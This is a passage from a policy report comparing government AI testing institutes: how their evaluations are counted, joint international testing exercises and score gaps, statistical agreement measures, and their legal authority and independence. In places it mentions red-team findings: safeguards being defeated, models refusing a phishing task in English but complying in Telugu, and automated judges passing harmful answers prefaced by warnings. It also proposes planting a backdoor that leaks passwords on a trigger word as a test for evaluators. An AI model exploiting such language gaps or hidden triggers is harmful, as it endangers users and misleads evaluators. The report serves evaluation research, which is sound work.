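| A single attempt at a task | 12 × 50 × 10 | 6,000 |

All four totals are accurate. If the US center and UK AISI both counted in the third way and always tested like this imaginary institute, the US center's 40 evaluations would cover between three and four models, and UK AISI's 30 models would count as 360 evaluations. Neither is known to count this way, and the real numbers depend on how many versions and risk areas each institute tested each time.

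Mythos Preview caused a similar problem. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the model had an early version and a much stronger April version. Some people thought Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at the early version's results. Someone counting UK AISI's published results on the two simulated networks could record one model, two versions or four combinations of version and network. If each combination had ten attempts, they could also record 40 attempts.

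To make their totals comparable, institutes would need at least three separate counts: models, versions, and risk areas tested for each version. They would also have to say how many tests took place before release. Even then, repeating an old test would count as much as inventing a new one. In April 2026, only Mythos Preview had finished the simulation The Last Ones. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had finished it too, so it was less useful for telling the best models apart.

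### Credits in developers' system cards

Companies' documents offer a partial check on work that institutes keep secret. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. If the card credits an institute with finding a weakness, the evidence comes from the developer that received the finding rather than from the institute, which wants credit for it.

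In July 2026 Transformer claimed that two recent cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US center. Transformer did not say how many vulnerabilities each card lists, and the claim remains unverified. Verifying it would require checking both cards, including any credits to unnamed government testers. The part about UK AISI is at least plausible, since the institute had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

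Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't show that the center found nothing. Its findings may have been classified, or the companies may have left them out because officials had told the center to stop publishing around then. Transformer also reports that the center seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline in June, which may have been too late for the results to be included in the card. The center had received credit earlier, in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements that followed from its work with UK AISI.

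These credits measure only part of an institute's work. A developer decides which institutes to credit, and a count of vulnerabilities gives a minor flaw the same weight as a serious one. An institute that measures how well a model can hack may do excellent work without finding any fault in the safeguards. Institutes that mostly test open models will rarely appear, because they don't need the developer's cooperation. A credit is therefore good evidence that an institute is capable, but an institute without one may still be capable.

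### The halt to American reports

In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the US center to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times reports that the halt was to last while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. The center continued to evaluate models internally.

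According to Budd, the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with AI developers and researchers. The secrecy could therefore keep developers, as well as the public, from learning what the testers found, which would leave developers unable to fix the problems.

The halt was not complete. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on NIST's website on 23 July, more than six weeks after the first reports of the halt, and the center updated it on 12 August. Officials may have made an exception because the model was Chinese or because UK AISI was a partner, but the published assessment contains no explanation. In November the Associated Press still wrote, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is a fair description of the general policy but leaves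 out at least one publication.

The same story dates the questions from Congress to August, but Budd sent his letter on 26 June. He did not oppose all secrecy. He praised the security agency's expertise, warned about foreign governments stealing technology, and asked that the two bodies work together. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

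The case for secrecy is strongest when a report would describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, because attackers could use the description before users were protected. Publishing test tasks can also spoil them for use on later models. A published pass mark could likewise undermine a test if a company adjusted its model to score just below the level that leads to government review.

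These reasons apply less well to Chinese models that anyone can download. Foreign governments and criminals can run their own tests on such a model, while many ordinary businesses cannot, so keeping the results secret mostly deprives those businesses. A report on an open model could still reveal a new method of attack, but the center could leave that part out. A general halt treats these reports the same as reports on unreleased American models.

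Secrecy about testing rules is harder to justify than secrecy about results. In September 2026 the Trump administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In November the administration declined to release important documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of the documents may contain sensitive details, but without the basic rules, outsiders cannot tell whether similar models receive similar treatment.

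When comparing institutes, it is best to treat the American record after June 2026 as missing rather than as zero. The public record would look much the same whether the center tested more models that summer than ever before or fewer. The older assessments are still good evidence of what the center's staff could do when they wrote them, but this evidence will weaken as models change and people leave.

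### What institutes could reveal about secret tests

An institute can describe secret work without publishing instructions for an attack. UK AISI's trends report does this by showing how models improved over time while withholding the most dangerous tasks. Institutes could also publish a short summary of each secret assessment, similar to the public answer with a classified annex that the senators requested. These summaries would be useful for comparing institutes if they included the following items.

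| What to publish | What outsiders could learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models, versions and risk areas tested in a year | How much the institute tested | A small number could identify an unreleased model |
| Number of attempts and computing limit | How thorough the tests were | Low |
| Use of human comparisons and checks on scoring | Whether the method was sound | Too much detail could expose the tasks |
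| Serious weaknesses found and fixed | Whether developers acted on the results | Attackers could learn about faults that remain |
| Number of results withheld, with reasons | How complete the public record is | Low |

Annual totals would be safer than monthly ones. If only one company were about to release a model in May, a report of one serious biological risk found that month would reveal whose model it was. Combining 12 months would usually hide this. Institutes could also delay publishing some details until the developer had fixed the fault, as security researchers often do with software vulnerabilities.

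Readers of a summary still have to trust the institute that wrote it. An auditor with security clearance could check the summaries by reading some of the secret assessments and comparing them with the public totals. The auditor would have to choose the sample, since an institute could otherwise submit its best work. If eight of 40 assessments had serious faults, a random sample of ten would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them.

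The auditor could then publish a judgment on whether the totals were accurate, the methods suitable and the conclusions justified. This would reveal much more about capacity than a count of reports, although it would work only if the government gave the auditor all the files and let unfavourable findings appear. Reading the files would also not be enough to find every danger that the testers had missed. For that, the auditor would need access to some of the models and enough skill to test them again.

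## The case for having institutes test the same model

A published test shows what one institute found, but not whether another institute would have found the same thing. On one view, institutes therefore have to show that they are comparable by testing the same model and reaching consistent results. If their scores differ, the cause must be chance or a difference in how they worked, and they can look for it together. They can make this comparison without first deciding whether secondees count as staff or whether testing a single model counts as one evaluation or several.

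### Joint tests by two institutes

In late 2024 the US center and UK AISI tested two American models before release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model came out on 22 October and published results in November. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as a joint evaluation, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the two had run "separate but complementary tests". The tests covered biology, hacking, software and safety. For biology the institutes published only the American results, so readers could not compare them with British ones.

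When access to a model is short, it makes sense for two institutes to run complementary tests, since they usually learn more from different tasks than from the same ones. But because the tasks differ, the results are poor evidence of whether the institutes' testing is comparable. If one institute finds a model weak at its hacking tasks and the other finds it strong, the tasks alone could explain the difference.

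The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* again uses the word "joint", which could mean that both institutes ran the same tasks, that they divided the tasks between them, or that each ran its own. Their scores would be directly comparable only if both ran the same tasks.

Pairs of institutes have continued to work together. The US center and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. A month earlier, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint evaluation of whether AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) expose sensitive data during ordinary use. They had noticed the problem during an exercise run by the Network.

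### The Network's exercises

The Network published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the role each of the ten members played in these tests and found no later joint tests. The table lists the two parts of the third test separately.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks and languages | Who ran the models |
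|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US center, UK AISI, Singapore |
| Multilingual safety, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia for one language each |
| Agents: fraud and data leakage, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, one open and one closed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea for variations |
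| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two public benchmarks | UK AISI, EU AI Office, Australia |

All nine members other than the US took part in the third exercise. The same nine appear in the report on the multilingual test. Adan and colleagues say the February 2025 exercise also covered cybersecurity, and they count the US as a participant.

These exercises are the best public evidence of how far two institutes' results can differ on the same model, though the Network did not design them to grade its members. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the work on agents, which was meant to improve methods, did not focus mainly on test results.

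### The same model with different scores

The clearest case is the pilot, in which the US center, UK AISI and Singapore's institute all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Their staff met weekly to coordinate. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives each institute's scores on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer.

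| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK AISI | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US center | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US center used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart, the largest gap of any pair. After sharing code and reading the model's answers together, the institutes found that their software picked out final answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore and the US center were 0.2 points apart. A reader who had seen only the first scores might have concluded that Singapore's institute was worse at bringing out the model's abilities, when the gap came from small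 differences in software.

The institutes' SQuAD2.0 scores differed because they prompted the model differently. Singapore and UK AISI gave it basic instructions. The US center had it reason first and spent extra time improving the instructions for this benchmark. Its F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives, was 9.4 points above UK AISI's. All three scores are valid, but they measure slightly different things. The US score is closer to what the model can do when testers work hard to help it.

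Translation affected scores in the later exercises. Staff adapting the agent tasks for other languages had to decide which parts of the software tools to translate, and a name changed in the task but not in the tool could make the tool fail. Canada's institute, which handled Telugu, found that models sometimes turned names back into English spelling and then failed to match them. In the Hindi version, Singapore replaced Kenya's mobile payment service, M-Pesa, with the Indian service Airtel Money, which made the task more realistic for Hindi speakers but no longer exactly the same as the original.

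Some of the differences between languages were real. In one task written by Kenya's institute, a user asks the agent to pose as a telephone company and send customers a fake link for resetting their payment PIN. Both models refused in English and complied in Telugu. But the Canadian testers warned that models could score higher on safety in Farsi partly because they used the tools too poorly to finish a harmful task.

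Graders were another source of difference. In the multilingual exercise, a language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the people disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu, and on more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. When a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, for example, the human grader rejected an answer that mentioned legal considerations and then explained what the test would need, but the judge accepted it.

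The judges' grades differed from human grades more often for agents. Seah and colleagues used two judges. Depending on the language, one differed from human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The models, tasks and languages had changed since the earlier exercise, so the increase is only a rough sign that agents are harder to grade.

Human graders sometimes disagreed with one another too. Singapore ran the main English agent test once per model, so the institutes were apparently grading the same answers. But in the sections they contributed, Canada reported an English pass rate of 57.1 percent for one model, South Korea 59.5 percent and France 60 percent. The gap was much larger for the other model on harmless tasks that an agent could handle unsafely, where Japan reported an English pass rate of 28 percent and Australia 12 percent. There were only 25 such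 tasks, so the two institutes probably disagreed about four of them. Japan cautioned that its labels for the models may not match the main report's, but most of its other English figures are the same as Australia's or close to them. Australia attributed the low score mainly to failures of the software tools, which a more lenient grader could have treated differently.

National law can also change a grade. One prompt in the multilingual exercise concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a request meant to be a copyright violation was legal there. Two institutes could therefore give the same answer opposite grades and both be right under their own law.

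Settings had a less consistent effect. In the hacking tests, the three institutes first ran both models with common settings and then changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the Intercode benchmark by about 39 percent. The same change had little effect on the other model, probably because its remaining settings already limited randomness. (One summary passage in the report swaps the two models, but the statistical analysis and the detailed results agree.) South Korea varied the temperature in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant effect. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool did not significantly change hacking scores overall.

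The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. In one set of runs with the standard instructions, the stronger model succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 percent on Cybench, which consists of professional-level challenges. If two institutes used different benchmarks and reported only a "success rate at hacking", their figures for the same model could therefore differ by a factor of six.

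### How measurement laboratories show agreement

National measurement laboratories have a formal way to tell whether differences like these matter. Each country's laboratory maintains its own standards for quantities such as mass and voltage, and exporters need other countries to accept its certificates. Since 1999 the laboratories have recognized each other's certificates under the Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). Two of the participants, NIST and France's LNE, also work on AI testing.

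The arrangement relies on key comparisons. In a typical one, a coordinating laboratory sends the same object, such as a metal weight, to each participant in turn. Each laboratory measures it with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The organisers then calculate a reference value, often from the participants' own results, and publish how far each laboratory's value was from it. To be recognised, a laboratory must also maintain a quality system and have the other laboratories review its claims about what it can measure.

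A common statistic for comparing two results is E_n:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard error, which gives a range that should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. The results agree if E_n is between −1 and 1.

Suppose two institutes test the same model on hacking. Each draws 100 tasks at random from the same large collection, and the model succeeds on 65 at the first institute and 48 at the second. The standard error of a success rate p on n independent tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.8 percentage points for the first institute and 5.0 for the second. Doubling these gives about 9.5 and 10.0, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 13.8. The results differ by 17 points, so E_n is 17 divided by 13.8, or about 1.2. Because the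 difference is larger than the combined uncertainty, the institutes should look for a cause.

The statistic has a weakness that matters for small institutes, which is that an institute could agree with all the others by testing very little. If the two institutes had each run only 25 tasks and recorded 16 and 12 successes, the difference would be almost as large, at 16 points, but E_n would fall to about 0.6 and the results would count as agreeing. A fair comparison would therefore set a maximum uncertainty in advance. It should also allow for chance, because two equally good institutes will fail the test about one time in 20. Ten institutes form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would disagree even if all ten worked perfectly.

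The formula also assumes that the two results are independent, which they are not if both institutes use the same tasks. Hard tasks will tend to lower both scores and easy ones will raise both, so the gap between the scores is less affected by luck than the formula assumes. The institutes then need a paired analysis, which compares the results task by task. With the same totals of 65 and 48, the results might look like this:

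| | Success at the second institute | Failure at the second institute |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the first institute | 45 | 20 |
| Failure at the first institute | 3 | 32 |

The 77 tasks with the same result at both institutes don't show which institute gets higher scores. Of the other 23, the model succeeded on 20 only at the first institute and on 3 only at the second. The standard error of the difference is now √(23 − 17²/100), or about 4.5 points. Dividing the 17-point difference by twice the standard error gives 1.9, which is much stronger evidence of disagreement than 1.2. If the institutes were equally likely to come out ahead on each of the 23 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 comparisons.

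South Korea's institute published counts of this kind when it compared languages. Among 239 pairs of answers to the same tasks, only the English answer passed in 50 and only the Korean answer passed in 9. Comparing two institutes' results in the same way would show which tasks they disagreed on and help them find out why. Institutes still need many tasks even if they repeat each one, because ten attempts at one task are not equivalent to attempts at ten independent tasks. In the hacking exercise, the uncertainty in the success rate fell little after about five attempts per task.

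In the pilot, the Network did not define its ± figures, but for GSM8K they match one standard error on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. If they are standard errors, the corrected British and American scores have an E_n of about 1.0, on the border of disagreement, although a proper analysis would pair the results by problem. Singapore's score has no ± figure, so its E_n cannot be calculated. On SQuAD2.0, the British and American scores have an E_n of about 9. A measurement laboratory would treat that as a serious failure, but here the institutes had knowingly chosen different instructions.

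### Differences between a model and a metal weight

Laboratories in a key comparison all try to find one number, such as the mass of a metal weight, but a model has no single true score on SQuAD2.0 because the score depends on the instructions. The institutes could solve part of this problem by fixing the model version, tasks, instructions, length limit and grading rules in advance. They would then all be measuring the same quantity, and a large E_n would suggest a mistake.

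But a strict procedure also leaves out much of the skill that the comparison is supposed to reveal. Bringing out a model's best performance is a large part of a tester's job, and an institute that follows someone else's instructions does not have to do it. Running two comparisons would be better. In the first, all institutes would follow the same procedure, and agreement among their results would show that they could carry out a test reliably. In the second, each institute would get the same model and amount of time but choose its own methods. A higher score would then suggest greater skill, provided that the institute had not adjusted its methods on the test tasks.

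A company can also update a model without changing its name, and even an open model can behave differently if institutes run it on different hardware or store its weights at different precision. Measurement laboratories have a milder version of this problem, since the objects they share can drift or suffer damage in transit. The coordinating laboratory can check for this by measuring the object again at the end, and a lead institute could likewise repeat some tasks after the others finish. This is simplest with open models, which the Network has mostly used.

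Unlike a physical weight, a test task can become less useful as models improve or train on it. The Network used GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 but acknowledged that models had probably reached the top of what these benchmarks could measure. If a model had also seen the public questions during training, two institutes could agree closely on a score that greatly overstated its ability, and the error would not show up in E_n.

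Agreement between institutes is generally weak evidence when they share a method, because they also share its faults. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that ran the task as written could have recorded similar failures. A keyword search also found signs of problems with the test environment in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts on that benchmark and 13 percent of the other's. The testers found these faults by reading records of what the models did, but institutes can compare scores without reading such records.

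When institutes cooperate during a test, their agreement can also become less informative. In the pilot, the three institutes debugged their code together until most of the gap on GSM8K disappeared. This improved the test, but the final scores no longer show what each institute would have found alone. Publishing Singapore's original 89.9 beside the corrected 96.2 preserved some of that information. Future exercises could preserve more by having each institute submit its results before seeing anyone else's, as measurement laboratories do.

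Planting a fault in the model would partly make up for the lack of a reference value. A trusted developer could train an open model to, for example, leak passwords when a user mentions a particular city, and then send it to several institutes without telling them what to look for. The organisers would know the right answer, so they could tell whether institutes that agreed had all found the fault or all missed it. An institute that found a planted fault might still miss a natural one, but finding it would be a harder test than producing the same percentage as other institutes.

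### What taking part shows about capacity

A country can be named on the cover of a joint report without having run a model. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages with its Moonshot toolkit and supplied the grading guide and scoring tool. Most other members translated prompts, graded answers and analysed results. If Singapore's institute had withdrawn halfway through, several of the others would have had no answers to grade.

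Adan and colleagues distinguish the kinds of control an institute can have over a test. An institute may set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, or only add tasks and languages to someone else's plan. It may also control the computers and the access to models, or depend on another institute for both. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

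Kenya's role grew, but Kenya did not gain this second kind of control. In the multilingual exercise, it graded and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. For the third exercise, it wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools, graded Kiswahili answers again and helped analyse the hacking results. The lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and chose how to score them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. They found none for Canada either, although Canada is rich and contributed substantial analyses of Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. So national income does not fully explain who ran the models. The records do not show whether the two countries lacked the means or took the work that needed doing.

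The evidence for some of the others is better. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises. France completed a full run on a model it hosted itself, with new instructions for the judge. South Korea tested one model at 11 temperatures and six other models of various sizes, with five runs for each. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). That is stronger evidence that the office can test models than its access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in 2026, because it may never have used that access for testing.

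Even the label "lead" needs checking, because accounts of the July 2025 report differ. The Australian government's version of the Network's report, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), lists Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders. Seah and colleagues name Singapore as the leader of one part and UK AISI as the leader of the other. Japan's count of leading roles therefore differs by one between the two documents.

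Institutes that did not run models also contributed difficult work. The two automated judges disagreed with Kenya's graders on 38 and 42 percent of the Kiswahili agent tasks, so a laboratory with excellent computers but no Kiswahili speakers would have produced many verdicts that Kenya's staff rejected. Kenya's ability to write and grade these tests is a capacity that some richer institutes lack, but it does not show that Kenya could run a test next month without help.

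Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would help members learn and make the exercises a better way to compare them. In the meantime, an institute could repeat the multilingual test, since both models are open and the prompts are public. Running the test on its own computers, grading the answers itself and explaining any difference from Singapore's scores would provide better evidence of its capacity than being named on another joint report.

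## The case for judging institutes by their authority and independence

An institute can test a model well, and get the same result as other institutes, without changing anything that the developer or the government does next. Some people would therefore judge institutes by what can happen after a bad result. In their view, testing matters only if it can affect a decision and nobody can alter the findings to suit a minister or protect a company. In July 2026 Transformer criticised the US center's position on these grounds. It praised the center's technical staff but pointed out that no federal official or AI company had a legal duty to listen to them.

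### Four properties that can come apart

"Authority" and "independence" cover four properties. Power to obtain information is a legal right to demand a model, documents or test results. Power to act on a finding is a right to restrict a model, order changes to it or fine its developer. Security of legal status depends on how hard it is for a government to close the institute, dismiss its director or give it different work. Freedom to report means the institute can send its findings unaltered to decision-makers and, where safe, to the public.

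A body can have some kinds of authority and independence without the others. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a right to see agencies' records and publishes most of its reports. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the office cannot order an agency to do anything. An export control office can stop a sale, but it works under a political head who can overrule it.

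Strengthening one of these properties can also weaken another. A company may be less open with a tester that can fine it, and a tester that can block a profitable model will attract more lobbying than one that only gives advice.

### What each body can do after a bad result

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which the office is part of, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information from a developer. If that information doesn't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

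After a bad result, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A developer that refuses to provide information or access, or to take a required measure, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

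These powers apply to models on the EU market, so they are of little use for obtaining a model that a developer gives only to approved partners in the US. The office is also not an independent agency. The Commission takes the strongest measures, and its other business with the American government, including trade negotiations, could make it reluctant to act against an American company.

UK AISI cannot issue orders, but it can warn the developer, brief ministers and pass its findings to bodies with more power. According to Transformer, it has more influence across government than the US center because it contributes to regulators' work and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency,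 as the institute's interim director.

The US center cannot issue orders either, and FedScoop noted in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorized it. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, and the executive order of 2 June did not change this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and it explicitly rules out using its framework for mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

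The US government has a strong power to act on a finding, but the center that tests the models doesn't hold it. The Commerce Department, which the center belongs to, imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June.

In the table below, "none confirmed" means only that the table has no verified example.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
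| Power to obtain information | Legal right, backed by fines | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements |
| Power to act on a finding | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Advice only | Advice only; its parent department can impose export controls |
| Security of legal status | Powers set by EU law | No founding statute | No founding statute |
| Freedom to report | Commission decides, within confidentiality rules | Publishes some results; part of a ministry | Publication mostly halted since June 2026 |
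| Use after a bad result | None confirmed | Developers fixed weaknesses it reported | Developers fixed weaknesses it reported with UK AISI |

Even if the EU AI Office has not used its powers, that would not mean much after only four months. A case takes time because the office has to gather evidence and the developer has a right to respond before the Commission fines it. A developer may also fix a fault quickly because it knows an order could follow, and outsiders would not see that the office's powers had prompted the fix.

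### The US center's leaders and the June decisions

The US center had three leaders between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that one suggested reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became the center's acting head, and it still had no permanent director in November.

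Fall was in charge when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. He was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline. But Transformer concludes that their tests had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and several business leaders. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, seems to have had less influence, although his department imposed the controls.

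Politico named seven officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none came from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials the following Monday. Later, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. According to Transformer, the center also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

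This is reasonable evidence that the center did not control the decisions, but weaker evidence that its work had no effect on them. Officials who never met Fall could still have read a summary of his staff's results. A test may also settle a technical question so completely that people argue only about trade or politics. The account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the participants had reasons to exaggerate their own importance.

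### The move towards the White House

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the center. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports directly to the president and Wiles. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force had started work by 16 October and was telling AI companies to report incidents.

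Under the plan The Information reported on 12 October, the three senior officials moving from the center to the White House would report to Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. According to CNA, the same report says Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, the White House has helped run the center since about April, when it removed Burns.

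In November, the Associated Press described informal reporting to the White House. This may be the same arrangement or a wider one, since the AP didn't name the office or say how many people it affects. Neither report establishes that anyone has formally changed jobs.

The move may give the center more influence. In June its testers had results but were not included in the main discussions. If its officials work for Kratsios and Cairncross, they may be able to explain a result before the administration makes a decision. Supporters also hope the move will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. The British example gives this view some support. If Leung's job advising the prime minister counts as a strength of UK AISI, similar closeness to the president should count in the US center's favour.

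The other reading is that the center loses independence. Critics fear that officials will change or tone down its findings to help the technology industry. Cairncross is one of the officials who told the center to stop publishing its assessments, and under the plan he would supervise some of its senior staff. Burns's removal also gives later directors reason to fear for their jobs if they report bad news. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the new leadership treats model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and leaves less attention for privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

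Both readings could be right, because people who work beside a decision-maker can influence decisions more easily but are also easier to pressure. For now, the evidence for a loss of independence is stronger, since publication has already halted and a director has been removed, while the extra influence is still a prediction. Signs of that influence would include a written assessment by the center that changed a White House decision, or one that the White House released despite disliking it.

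On 3 December, US officials met the six companies that had signed the president's voluntary safety accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no role for the center in the meeting or the commitments. A company can limit what its auditor sees or replace the auditor, so these arrangements would not provide the independence that the center may be losing.

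The British comparison also has limits. UK AISI is close to ministers, but it has continued to publish, and its director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, which was awkward for the government. But most of the models it tests are American, so a bad result rarely embarrasses a large British company. Having to report a serious fault in a model while ministers were negotiating an investment with the developer would be a harder test of its independence.

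### What H.R. 9363 would change

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the center the statutory basis it lacks. The most detailed public version is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text dated 22 June. The committee amended it further before approving it, so some details may have changed.

The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish the center within NIST and appoint a qualified director, so a future administration could not simply close it, although the section establishing it would expire after five years. The center could hire up to 15 experts at higher pay, and the secretary could study whether to move it out of NIST.

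The director would gain the right to join any interagency process on AI policy that the president's executive office convenes, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This only partly addresses the center's small role in the June decisions, as Transformer described it, because the right would cover formal meetings, while Sacks and the business leaders seem to have relied on informal access to the president.

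The bill would do less for the director's independence. It sets no fixed term and no grounds for dismissal, so it might not have protected Burns. It allows the director to publish evaluations but does not require it, and a director who is easy to dismiss may choose not to publish.

The center would still have no power to obtain a model or act on a finding. Agreements with developers would remain voluntary, and the House Science Committee text denies the director any power to regulate or enforce. Under the same text, if a company gives the center information about an activity, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate that activity, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent. These rules would probably make companies more willing to share information, but they might prevent a regulator from relying on the center's evidence about a dangerous model.

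The text does not say whether the center's own test results count as information from the company. If they do, developers could block reports on unreleased American models but not reports on Chinese models that anyone can download. The center's publications since 2025 already have much the same imbalance.

Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, introduced it on 18 June. The committee approved it a week later (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), by 29 votes to 0 according to the bill tracker Modern Action. The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte said then that a bill combining it with others could get a vote in December.

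Little time remains, because bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. The unanimous vote suggests that a similar bill could succeed in the new Congress, but a member would have to reintroduce it.

Another bill would give much stronger powers to the National Security Agency (NSA), not to the center. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the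 government missed its deadline. If the bill passed, the US would have stronger powers over unreleased models than the EU, but the center's own legal powers might not increase.

### Authority without skill

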